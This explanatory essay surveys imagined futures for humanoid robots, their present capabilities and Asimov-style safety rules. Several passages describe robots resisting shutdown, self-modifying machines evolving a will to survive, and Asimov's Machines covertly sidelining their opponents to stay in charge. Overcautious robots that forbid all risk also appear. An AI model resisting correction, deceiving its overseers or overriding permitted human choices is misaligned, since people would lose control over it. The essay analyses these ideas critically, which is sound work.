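# Will humanoid robots stay subordinate to humans? Servants, partners and rivals

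## What futures are imagined for humanoid robots?

A humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped robot intended to work in places and with tools designed for people. An ordinary factory robot is an arm on a fixed stand, and engineers arrange the work around it. A humanoid could in principle walk into an existing kitchen, open a drawer and use a knife. An AI system turns camera images and instructions into the robot's movements. The business newspaper Mint reported in early January 2026 that Tesla, Figure, 1X, Boston Dynamics and several Chinese firms were developing humanoids. Some of their competitors think the human shape is a mistake. Evan Beard, whose company sells factory robots on wheels, pointed out that a humanoid can fall on someone when its power goes off.

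Writers imagined artificial workers long before anyone could build them, mostly as servants, partners or rivals. These visions differ in whether the robots stay subordinate, meaning that people have the final say over what the robots do and whether they are switched on.

### Four futures

The futures imagined for humanoid robots differ in who has the final say and whose goals the robots' work serves. Those with the final say are often the ones whose goals are served, but not always, so there are four possible futures.

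| Future | Who has the last word | Whose ends the robots serve |
|---|---|---|
| Robots as servants | People | Those of the people who give the orders |
| Robots as partners | People on most matters, robots on some | People's and the robots' own |
| Displacement without revolt | People on paper, though fewer and fewer of them in practice | Those of firms and states that no longer need most people |
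| Robot rule | Robots | The robots' own, perhaps with some care for people |

Suppose a household robot cooks and cleans for an old man and helps him up the stairs. It is one of a million identical machines, and one company updates their software overnight. If the robot is a servant, it cooks what he asks for. His daughter can switch it off, the company can recall the whole fleet, and a court can order the company to do so.

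As a partner, the same robot might have the right to decline certain orders, or a guardian who speaks for it when the company wants to wipe its memory. The fleet might have some legal standing. People would still decide most things, but they would have to consider the robots' interests.

In the displacement future, the old man's robot still makes supper and does as he says. But the robot fleet now also does the nursing, farming and policing, and his daughter can offer no work that an employer would pay for. She can't threaten to strike, and the state no longer depends on her taxes. People could still switch off all million robots, but they don't, because that would close the hospitals and cut off the food supply. Researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for this step-by-step loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, culture and the state.

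Under robot rule, the daughter presses the off switch and the robot keeps going or catches her wrist, and the other robots in the fleet do the same that night. This would be one form of AI takeover, the general term for AI systems gaining the power to override human decisions, whether suddenly or gradually. The robot might well still give the old man his supper. The fleet matters because a technician can deal with one robot that ignores its owner, but a fault in software shared by a million robots affects them all.

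### Obedience, alignment and control

Suppose the old man forgets that he has taken his evening tablets and tells the robot to bring them again. A robot that hands them over is obedient: it does what he tells it, whether or not the order is a good one. It is not aligned. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want it to pursue, and neither the daughter nor the doctor wants a double dose, nor would the man himself in a clearer moment. A robot that keeps the tablets back and telephones the daughter is aligned and disobedient. (Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the best-known attempt to say in advance which orders a robot should refuse.)

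Now suppose the daughter arrives, decides that the robot has misjudged the situation, and reaches for the switch. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, so a corrigible robot lets her turn it off even if it predicts that this will harm her father. Control is people's ability to stop, correct or limit a system even if it is not aligned. Means of control, which people need most when corrigibility fails, include a switch that physically cuts the motors, motors too weak to hurt anyone, and a lock on the medicine cupboard.

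A subordinate robot therefore does not have to obey every order. The one that withholds the tablets and then lets the daughter switch it off disobeys her father but still leaves the final decision to people. The reverse case is more worrying, since a robot that is not subordinate could obey every order for years simply because none had yet conflicted with its goals.

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. A dishwasher has no moral status, so its owner wrongs nobody by throwing it out. If a household robot had moral status, perhaps because it could suffer, both owning it and switching it off would need a justification.

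### Butler's successors

The idea of machines as rivals goes back to the 1860s. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who had read *The Origin of Species* soon after it appeared in 1859. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, alongside plants and animals. He argued that it had advanced from the lever to the steamship in far less time than animals take to change, and that usefulness to humans shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. His example was the watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Since engineers kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

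Butler expected machines to treat people well. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better in that condition than in his present wild one. Machines need people to build, fuel and repair them, so they would look after people much as farmers look after their stock. Butler thought this would last only until machines had reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that machinery was already making machinery.

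At the end of the letter he called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, and dependence alone does not prove servitude, since people cannot do without wheat either and it does not govern them. But the argument has some merit, because people who depend on a machine too much to switch it off have lost one of the main ways of keeping final control over it.

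Butler kept returning to the subject without settling on one view. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces his thinking from a second letter of 1865, in which machines are extensions of the human body that improve the species, to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, where the tone darkens again. In the novel, people and machines evolve together, driven by the market. Makers have an interest in machines that "breed better and better", as Butler put it, and buyers in machines that save effort, until human bodies begin to waste away from lack of use. Butler also dropped the assumption that a machine must give birth to its own copy. Most machines are made with the help of other machines, so machinery can reproduce as a whole society, much as some flowers need a bee to reproduce. The novel is an early account of machines displacing humans without anyone rebelling or planning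 it.

### The play that named the robot

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* came out in Czech in 1920 and premiered in Prague in 1921. John Jordan, a technology analyst, explains in The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* that "robot" comes from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and that the Slavic root behind it means "slave". Čapek credited the word to his brother Josef, a painter, in a 1933 newspaper article that the literary journal Blackbird (2022) recounts. The first robots were workers made of artificial flesh, which the factory mixed in vats, and had no metal in them.

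In the English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), a factory on an island makes robots. Their designer, an engineer, left out everything that did not help with work, including pleasure and almost all pain. Each robot costs 150 dollars and replaces two and a half workmen. Harry Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years goods will be practically free. "There will be no poverty", he says, and people will live only to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, objects that there was some virtue in toil.

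Helena Glory arrives on behalf of the Humanity League, which has two hundred thousand members and wants to free the robots and pay them wages. The managers are amused, because the robots want nothing that wages could buy. They admit that a robot occasionally throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. They call this "Robot's Cramp", blame a fault in the mechanism, and send the robot to the stamping mill. Helena sees it as the beginnings of a soul. Neither she nor the managers can observe anything that would settle who is right.

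The second act takes place ten years later, and much has gone wrong through no fault of the robots. Workers in America have smashed robots, and people have armed the robots against the workers. Governments have bought robots as soldiers, and these obedient soldiers have killed seven hundred thousand civilians, evidently on their commander's orders. Women have stopped having children. Dr. Gall, the head of the research department, says that people "are becoming superfluous". The universities petition for a limit on robot production, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want bigger armies. Jordan observes that the humans are doomed before the revolt begins.

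The robots revolt after Gall, at Helena's wish, secretly makes a few hundred of them more like human beings. The ringleaders come from this group. One of them, Radius, tells Helena, "I want to be master over people." The robots then issue a manifesto ordering all the world's robots to kill mankind, spare the factories, and go back to work. The managers believe they can bargain with the manuscript containing the formula for making robots, because without it the robots cannot replace themselves as they wear out. But Helena has just burnt it, so the robots win and face extinction. They spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands, and he cannot reconstruct the formula.

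Čapek's play is not evidence about what machines will do, but he was more careful about causes than many of his imitators. His robots rebel only after someone gives them new dispositions; as originally made, they feel no resentment at being servants. Domin proposes a method of control that sounds quite modern, in which factories in every country would make robots of different colours and languages so that they could never unite against people. The four futures can also follow one another. In the play, robots go from serving people to displacing them to ruling them within about ten years, and along the way Helena's league argues for something close to partnership.

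Fewer writers have imagined robots as partners. Taylor and Dorin describe one such story, *The Last Evolution* (1932) by the American editor John W. Campbell, in which people and intelligent machines live together in peace, with people supplying creativity and machines supplying logic. Invaders from another solar system, not the machines, eventually wipe out humanity.

### Abundance and inheritance

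Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, now makes much the same promise as Domin. According to Mint, he says that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, could eliminate poverty and the need for work. He imagines it working in factories and homes, performing surgery, and helping people settle Mars, and he has told investors that it could bring in "infinite" revenue. Adam Jonas, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, forecasts revenue of 7.5 trillion dollars a year for the whole humanoid industry by 2050.

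Musk is not a neutral forecaster, because his pay package, which could be worth a trillion dollars, depends partly on the sale of at least a million of these robots. When Mint's report appeared, Tesla was making each one by hand, and engineers often steered them remotely at public events. Some of its former manufacturing engineers thought that machines shaped for a particular task would do most factory jobs better. ARK Invest, which is very optimistic about Tesla, left Optimus out of its financial model for 2029. The promise could still prove true in the long run, but it would take more than working robots. Cheap goods relieve the poverty of people who have some claim on them, through wages, ownership or the state, and if nobody needed to work, wages would no longer provide that claim. Alquist makes a similar point to Domin when he says that the company's shareholders dream only of dividends.

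The best-known modern forecasts of the opposite outcome came from roboticists. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec predicted that machines would reach human equivalence within forty years, by 2028, according to the Social Science Research Council's entry for the book. After that he expected a "postbiological world dominated by self-improving, thinking machines", as different from the world of living things as that world is from the lifeless chemistry before it. Leithauser's review of the book, *No Loyalty to DNA*, described this as a split in the tree of life deeper than the one between plants and animals.

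Moravec did not mean this as a warning. In his title, the machines are our children, and parents do not usually regard it as a defeat when their children outlive them. He was troubled by how much of a person's mental life dies with the body, while the genes carry on in descendants. According to another reviewer, Rasmus, one remedy he had in mind was to move human intelligence out of the body so that it could go on evolving. On that view, the line between people and their successors blurs, and it becomes unclear whether anyone has lost. The argument depends heavily on what the successors would be like. If they had no experiences, or cared for nothing that people care for, it would be odd to call them children.

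Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, reached a similar forecast in 1997 and liked it much less. The subtitle of his *March of the Machines* was *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. His argument has several parts:

- Automation saves money, so firms will keep extending it, and machines will in time become more intelligent than people.
- Rival armies will keep giving their robotic weapons more autonomy, because the side that holds back risks losing.
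- Some machines will be able to modify themselves. Those that happen to change towards a "will to survive" are the ones more likely to resist being switched off, even if no machine started out with any intention of taking over.

Self-preservation is the most interesting part because it requires neither malice nor a human error like Gall's. It is Butler's evolutionary argument without the human breeder. It does require machines that alter themselves and vary, and people who fail to weed out the ones that resist. Warwick's critics thought he had taken far too much of this for granted. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, objected that computers are "expressions of our power: we use the machines; they don't use us". He also pointed out Warwick's suggestion that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. Don Braben, in *New Scientist*, complained that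 Warwick never clearly defined intelligence. The physiologists V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva called machines man-made human organs, which is close to Butler's view of 1865, and added that people could use other machines to put down any that rebelled.

Durant was right about the computers of 1997, but Warwick was writing about machines that did not exist yet. Medvedev and Aldasheva's reply is stronger, but it works only if the loyal machines do not share the fault of the disloyal ones, and they might if they all run the same software. According to the blurb of the 1997 edition of Warwick's book, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years. In 2014 the journalist Martin Robbins cited such predictions as extravagant claims that had damaged the field's reputation. Warwick's mistaken timetable does not refute his proposed mechanism, but it is a reason to want more than a plausible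 story before believing in it.

Musk and Warwick both assume that robots will come to do most of what people do, and expect money to drive this change. Musk is hopeful about this future, but has also said that he fears AI could develop beyond human control.

### What would decide between them

Part of the disagreement is about engineering. The abundance Musk describes and the displacement of workers both require robots that can do most jobs cheaply and without remote human control. If their hands and judgement never become good enough, humanoids will remain expensive equipment and none of the four futures will fully happen.

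If robots do become good enough, robot rule depends on whether capable machines tend to resist shutdown, as Warwick expected, and whether people can still stop them when they do. It also depends on whether machines can build and repair themselves. Butler's kindly masters and Domin's trump card both assume that they cannot. As long as machines need people for this work, even hostile ones have a reason to keep people alive.

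Robots obey people in both the servant future and the displacement future, so no test on a robot could tell the two apart. The futures differ in who owns the robots, who may give them orders, and whether people whose work is no longer needed still have any influence.

The moral questions would remain even if all of that were answered. If robots have moral status, keeping them as willing servants may be unjust however content their owners are, and people may owe them partnership. If robots have none, people can still ask, as Alquist does, whether they would live well as an aristocracy served by machines. Moravec's readers also have to decide whether it would be a loss if artificial descendants replaced humanity. Someone who agrees with him that it would not be could accept all of Warwick's predictions and look forward to them.

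## What can humanoid robots do today?

The humanoid robots of late 2026 can walk, fold laundry, sort car parts and load a dishwasher, usually in places their makers have chosen. They can do less than the robots in Musk's promise and Warwick's warning, which can do most of what people do. Factories, most of them in China, already make humanoids by the thousand, but engineers disagree about how soon the robots will be able to do much more.

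### From an instruction to a movement

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Mint the example of clearing a dinner table, a useful job that "even a child" can do but that is still hard for robots. Suppose someone gives that job to a Figure 03, a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure AI. The robot's control software has three layers, which run at different speeds. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* calls them System 2, System 1 and System 0.

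System 2 receives the request. It is a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. It works out which objects in the room the request refers to and puts the steps in order: walk to the table, pick up the plate, take it to the sink, come back for the glass. In *Helix 02*, it passes an intention to the faster layers rather than moving the robot itself, according to the technology blog Bit Rebels. In the first version of Helix, this top layer was a language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it ran only seven to nine times a second, as the AI news site The Decoder reported. At that speed it can decide which plate to pick up next, but it can't react in time to save a slipping glass.

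System 1 turns the intention into movement. About 200 times a second, it takes in camera images from the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and current joint positions, and sets a target position for each joint from the legs to the fingers. If the plate slides as the hand closes on it, System 1 changes the targets. Figure calls Helix 02 as a whole a vision-language-action model, the engineering term for a model that turns images and instructions into movements.

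System 0 keeps the robot balanced. When the robot leans over the table and lifts a stack of plates, its centre of gravity shifts, and the legs and trunk have to compensate at once. This layer runs a thousand times a second and converts the joint targets into motor commands. It has 10 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. Figure trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data and says it replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to The Decoder.

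When a humanoid robot's software is not good enough, a person can control the robot remotely. This is called teleoperation, and onlookers can easily miss it. At a Tesla event in Burbank, California, in October 2024, some Optimus robots performed a preprogrammed dance while others served drinks. Mint found that engineers in body suits and virtual-reality headsets were controlling the robots behind the bar, so guests who chatted with a robot barman were dealing with an engineer. Each robot also needed someone with a laptop and several people to monitor its physical condition.

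### Where a goal could sit

A robot that resisted its owners, as Warwick feared, would need something like a goal, and some of the three layers are more likely than others to contain one.

System 0 keeps the robot upright much as a thermostat holds a temperature. It counteracts a shove whether it comes from a child or a gust of wind, and it contains no information about kitchens, owners or off switches. System 1 steers the hand towards a plate for a second or two, then towards the next target. Both layers pursue short-lived targets that are set elsewhere.

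A system has a goal, in the ordinary sense, if it works towards a state of affairs by new means when the first means fail. If the sink is full, for example, the robot has to work out that the plates could go on the counter, and only System 2 could do that. Pursuing a goal such as staying switched on would be harder, because the model would have to represent its own shutdown, connect it with tasks left undone, and plan further ahead than the next few plates. Whether humanoids might resist people therefore depends mostly on the top layer, System 2, which in the first Helix was closely related to the language models behind chatbots.

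The lower layers can still be dangerous without pursuing a goal. For example, training could produce a balance controller that grabs the nearest solid object when the robot tips, and that object might be someone's arm. Goals can also come from outside the robot. During teleoperation, the operator supplies them, and an AI system on a distant computer could in principle take the operator's place.

### How many robots there are

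Three organisations counted the humanoids that makers shipped in the first half of 2026, and ChinaTechNews (2026) put their totals side by side.

| Who counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 | Makers included |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | All countries |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | All countries |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry body | More than 30,000 | Chinese only |

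These figures cannot all be right, since Chinese makers cannot have shipped more robots than the whole world did. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid (some might include a torso on wheels, say, or a small model for schools), and an industry alliance has some reason to count generously. Estimates also differ for single companies. AgiBot of China, the market leader, shipped about 8,400 robots according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), which uses the total of 19,100. AgiBot says 9,700, citing Counterpoint. Its market share is almost the same either way, at 44 or 43 per cent, so the estimates differ more on the size of the market than on who leads it.

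TechNode's total for the same months of 2025 was about 5,100, so shipments almost quadrupled in a year, and Counterpoint estimates a similar increase. The Chinese share, now more than 97 per cent, was already high in 2025. *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley put it at about 90 per cent of 13,000 to 16,000 robots that year, when the American makers Figure, Tesla and Agility each shipped only a few hundred. Stanciuc says China leads partly because more than half of the hundred most important suppliers of parts such as gears, motors and 3D cameras are Chinese, so Chinese robot makers can build faster and more cheaply than rivals who import.

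By September 2026 AgiBot had built its 20,000th robot, according to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The company's revenue for the first half of the year was close to 2 billion yuan, or 300 million dollars, which is at most about 31,000 dollars for each of the 9,700 robots. Its rival Unitree reported a profit of 387 million yuan for the first nine months. Some firms can therefore already make money from humanoids.

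However, shipment figures only count robots that have left the factory. TechNode puts more than 70 per cent of the 2026 shipments under industrial and commercial use, compared with about 50 per cent a year earlier, but commercial use is a broad category. Global Times, for example, illustrated its report with an AgiBot robot performing a tea ceremony at a theme park. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that the industry had at first relied on demonstration orders and state-backed pilot projects but was now moving into regular commercial use. Others in the industry were more cautious and said the real value would come from steady work in places like factories and shopping malls.

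Tesla is at a much earlier stage. On 21 October 2026 it announced that it had begun making Optimus on a new line in Fremont, California, and called these its first "production-quality" robots, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year. As of 8 November, it had not said how many it had made, according to Tesla Mag's dossier *Optimus*, and it expected to deliver the first ones to outside customers around the end of 2027. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reports that Figure has built more than a thousand of its current model in a plant that could make 12,000 a year.

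### Demonstrations and factory work

On 27 January 2026, Figure released a film of a robot in a full-sized kitchen emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes away in cabinets, then reloading the machine and starting it. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the sequence took four minutes and comprised 61 actions, all without human intervention, according to the company. With its hands full, the robot shut a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

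The Decoder pointed out that Figure had not given an error rate or said how many attempts the film needed, that the dishes were plastic, and that the robot might have failed in another kitchen. The missing error rate matters because small error rates add up over a long task. A robot that gets each action right 99 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will complete 61 actions in a row only about 54 per cent of the time. If it got each action right 99.9 per cent of the time, it would finish about 94 per cent of the time. A household would want the more reliable robot, but a film of one success could show either.

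Factory work is better evidence because it goes on for months. In 2025 Figure's previous model placed sheet-metal parts for welding in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. BMW Group (2026) credits it with helping to produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months and concludes that humanoids can do precise, repeatable steps safely in real production. But ordinary factory arms are also good at repeatable steps, so the work tested the robot's endurance more than its versatility.

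The job that Figure 03 took up at the same plant in June 2026 is harder. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot has to pick them out, put each one in the correct slot of a trolley, and pull a heavy cart. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains that a fixed series of motions would fail because the parts may have shifted or turned in transit, or may hide one another, so the robot has to look and correct itself each time, often while moving its feet. Figure describes this trial as a "first demonstration". BMW told the trade magazine Automotive Logistics, in *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, that it was validating the application and gathering experience, and it gave no target for the number of robots. None of these accounts mentions how many parts the robot sorts in an hour, how often a person has to step in, or how the cost compares with a human worker's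 wages.

Tesla planned to put a commercial version of Optimus to work in its own factories by the end of 2025 but then backed away from that date, Mint reported. In October 2026, Musk acknowledged that the robots still struggled to carry out varied tasks independently, according to TechRadar.

### Batteries, wear, hands and data

A Figure 03 works for four to five hours on one charge, so Figure runs two robots in tandem, with one working while the other charges wirelessly. This raises costs for a factory, because every post that must be filled round the clock needs at least two robots. It also means that today's humanoid robots will stop within hours if people deny them access to a charger.

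Wear is a less visible problem. Musk said in October that Tesla still had to improve some components to make Optimus safe and keep it from wearing out quickly, according to *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*, an article on the Argentine business site iProfesional. Figure has had one of its robots walk on a treadmill for nine days, which is a fair test of the legs but not of the hands. At Tesla, the hands have been the hardest part to design, because they must be strong enough to lift a toolbox and sensitive enough to hold an egg, with motors small enough to fit.

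Humanoid robots also lack training data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, and Tesla's driving software learns from its customers' cars, but no comparable store of robot experience exists. *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Musk told investors on 21 October, "We actually need to make a lot of Optimi". He wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks at what he calls an Optimus Academy, and Tesla would train the next version of the software on the results. Tesla would therefore have to build about as many humanoids as the whole world shipped in half a year before Optimus became good at its job. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software team, said that the robots would first learn by watching people. Musk also warned that reaching 20,000 robots a week would take at least another year, because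 some 10,000 things have to go right and production can move only as fast as the slowest of them.

### Can robots learn dexterity?

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who has been making robots for three decades and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that current training methods will ever be enough. His 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps many billions, that investors and technology companies are spending on their training.

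Brooks's argument centers on touch. Companies train their robots largely on video of people at work, which shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or what the skin feels. People rely on those sensations all the time. Someone washing up in cloudy water can find a fork and tell which end is sharp by feel. Brooks argues that machine learning did well with speech and images because engineers already knew how to record and prepare the relevant signal. They have no such tradition for touch, and collecting more video won't create one.

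Brooks expects plenty of humanoids in fifteen years' time, though he thinks they will look like neither today's machines nor people. But he rejects the idea of an all-purpose assistant, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him in Fortune as calling "pure fantasy thinking".

The best reply to Brooks comes from Figure's work, although the company was not answering him. Figure AI's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* reports that the same model that had learned to fold laundry and rearrange packages learned to load a dishwasher with "nothing more than new data". Dishes are slippery and come in cluttered stacks, and the racks leave only centimetres to spare. If one model can learn such different skills without being redesigned, it might learn finer skills from more data of the right kind. Figure's latest hands can now collect some of that data with touch sensors in the fingers and cameras in the palms.

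The touch sensors help the robots, but their use also suggests that Brooks is partly right, since a company that thought video was enough would probably not add them. Figure's largest source of data is still video. Its app records people doing everyday tasks, and users have uploaded about 37.5 million clips, TechRadar reports, but the clips contain no pressure readings. Tesla's academy would be a more direct test of Brooks's argument, because a robot that practises with its own hands can record what it touches, provided the hands can sense enough.

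Figure has shown that a humanoid can learn several fairly coarse handling jobs from data, and anyone who took Brooks to deny that was too pessimistic. His narrower claim about fine work still stands. Plastic dishes survive a grip that would break a wine glass. A robot that cleared real glasses from a stranger's table, week after week, would be strong evidence against that claim.

### A language model and a robot dog

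Brooks's objection applies to the hands and to System 1. The top layer has improved much faster, and some of the clearest evidence comes from a robot without hands. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, tested whether Claude could help people program a four-legged robot that anyone can buy. Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, one with Claude and one without, and gave each team a day to make its robot dog fetch a beach ball.

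Each team first drove its robot dog with the manufacturer's controller. Then the teams had to connect their own computers to the dogs, read the camera and laser sensor, and write a program to steer them. Finally, each dog had to find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the hardware, where contradictory advice online misled the other team until the organisers gave it a hint. Neither dog managed to fetch the ball on its own.

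A robot can obey its instructions and still be dangerous. The Claude team programmed its robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog followed the program exactly and charged at the table until an organiser grabbed it and switched it off.

The follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), left most of the work to Claude Opus 4.7. It used the same tasks, except those with a hand-held controller. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. An earlier model, Opus 4.1 from August 2025, had been unable to do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181, while Opus 4.7 took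 under ten minutes on average. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from general progress.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It found the ball and moved the robot dog behind it, but its pushes were clumsy, because bringing the ball back requires watching it drift and immediately adjusting the next push. People using a controller managed this after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it. In a humanoid, System 1 handles this continuous correction, so the model was weak roughly where Brooks would expect, though it was strong at higher-level planning and programming.

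The experiment was small, as Anthropic admits, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The human times come from beginners who had one day with the robot, and a practised engineer would have been much faster. The change in what the models could do alone is harder to dismiss, because it happened on the same tasks in less than a year. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real-world settings, have since run tests with flying drones in which a model has to find a target and follow it.

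For humanoids, this means that the part of the system that could hold a goal need not come from the robot's maker. Someone could connect a general-purpose model to a robot it was never trained on, and the model would increasingly be able to work out the connection itself. The robot would then act on the model's dispositions, good or bad, though for now it would do so clumsily.

### Unitree's self-improving software

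Unitree wants AI to write its robots' software. In October 2026 its founder, Wang Xingxing, presented Unitree Rehearsal, a project in which an AI system would write control code, build simulations to test it, and use the results to improve it. Engineers now do this by hand, which Wang called "relatively inefficient". TechRadar, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that people would still give feedback and assess the robots' performance, but that Unitree wants to automate as much of the process as it can. Wang said the company's robots could be cleaning rooms as early as 2027.

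Unitree calls the robots "self-evolving", a strong name for a plan without published results. Opus 4.7's quick work on the robot dog makes the programming half believable. It is more doubtful that simulation can teach robots to clean rooms. Simulation already works well for balance, as Figure's System 0 shows, but simulating a sponge accurately requires knowing how real sponges squash and drag, which is close to the knowledge of touch that Brooks says is missing.

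Unitree Rehearsal would be a mild form of the self-altering machinery that Warwick feared. The people who assess the robots can reject a bad update as long as they understand what it changes, which will get harder if the AI produces new versions faster than people can read them. A performance test would catch a robot that drops plates, but it might well pass one that cleans beautifully and has also acquired a habit nobody thought to test for.

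## Can rules tell a robot when to obey and when to refuse?

One way to guard against bad habits in a robot is to write down what it must and must not do. The rules would also have to cover when to refuse orders, since the household robot that withholds an old man's second dose of tablets is right to disobey him. The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published his laws of robotics in the 1942 short story "Runaround", then spent decades writing stories in which they go wrong.

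### The Three Laws

In order of priority, Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, except those that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

A robot under Asimov's Three Laws refuses an order to hit someone, but walks into a fire if its owner tells it to. Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which takes priority over the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, let humanity come to harm.

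In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. One of them gives the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires obedience, acts on Speedy only weakly. Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law, which requires self-protection. Volcanic gas near the selenium pool could corrode the robot, so it approaches until the danger outweighs the order, then backs away. It ends up running in circles at the distance where the two laws balance, while the men are running out of time. One of them finally walks into danger himself, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law, which requires it to protect humans, outweighs the other two.

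Speedy gets stuck because its laws have strengths as well as ranks. If only the ranks counted, it would have obeyed and perhaps destroyed itself on a casual errand. The strengths are meant to prevent such waste, but they make deadlock possible.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that follow the laws end up in charge of humanity. Four huge computers, called the Machines, run the world's economy in 2052, and a politician notices that they are making small errors. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, works out that the errors are deliberate. They reduce the influence of people who oppose the Machines while doing those people little other harm. The Machines have applied the First Law to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer without them, so they have to stay in charge, and they have to hide this because knowing it would hurt people. The politician protests that mankind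 has lost its say in its own future, and Calvin replies that mankind never really had one.

If the final say is what counts, the Machines are in charge, although they govern gently. They took over without rebelling, by following a rule that protects people, and they are cleverer than the people it protects.

### Harm, humans and hidden poison

Suppose the old man wants to walk to the shop on an icy morning. He might fall and break a hip, but if he stays indoors all winter, he will grow weak and lonely. A programmer who wanted to turn the First Law into code would have to decide how likely an injury must be before it counts, how far ahead the robot should look, and how to weigh bruises against humiliation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a robot can always do something to make harm slightly less likely. If the First Law requires it to keep that risk as low as possible, it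 will never act on the Second Law. Jack Williamson had imagined such robots in his 1947 story "With Folded Hands". They are built to serve people and guard them from harm, and they forbid anything risky until people have nothing left to do.

"Human" looks easier to define, but someone may gain by defining it narrowly. In Asimov's later novels, the people of the planet Solaria build robots that count only those with a Solarian accent as human, so the robots can kill a visitor without breaking the First Law.

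Even perfect definitions would not be enough, because a robot can only avoid the harm it knows about. A detective in Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* points out that a murderer could have one robot put an unfamiliar liquid into a glass and another serve the drink, without either knowing that it was poisoning anyone.

Roger Clarke analysed Asimov's laws in detail and concluded that the stories as a whole disprove the idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods, two American engineering professors, proposed replacement laws that put more of the responsibility on people. Under the first, nobody may deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards.

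### Rules in plain English

When the writer Peter Singer asked roboticists in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, they objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes this objection and argues that it no longer holds, because foundation models can read English. In a robot like Figure's, the rules would go to System 2, the slow top layer that interprets requests.

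The team, most of it at Google DeepMind, calls a set of written rules for a robot a constitution. To use one, a developer simply puts its text in front of every request to the model. Writing good rules is harder. Instead of starting with grand principles, the researchers had AI models produce rules from ordinary scenes:

1. They took a picture from a camera worn by a person or mounted on a robot doing everyday jobs in a home or office.
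2. A model suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator drew it.
3. The model imagined several situations for the new picture and wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg suits a demolition robot, but not a robot butler clearing the table.
4. The model wrote rules to exclude the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

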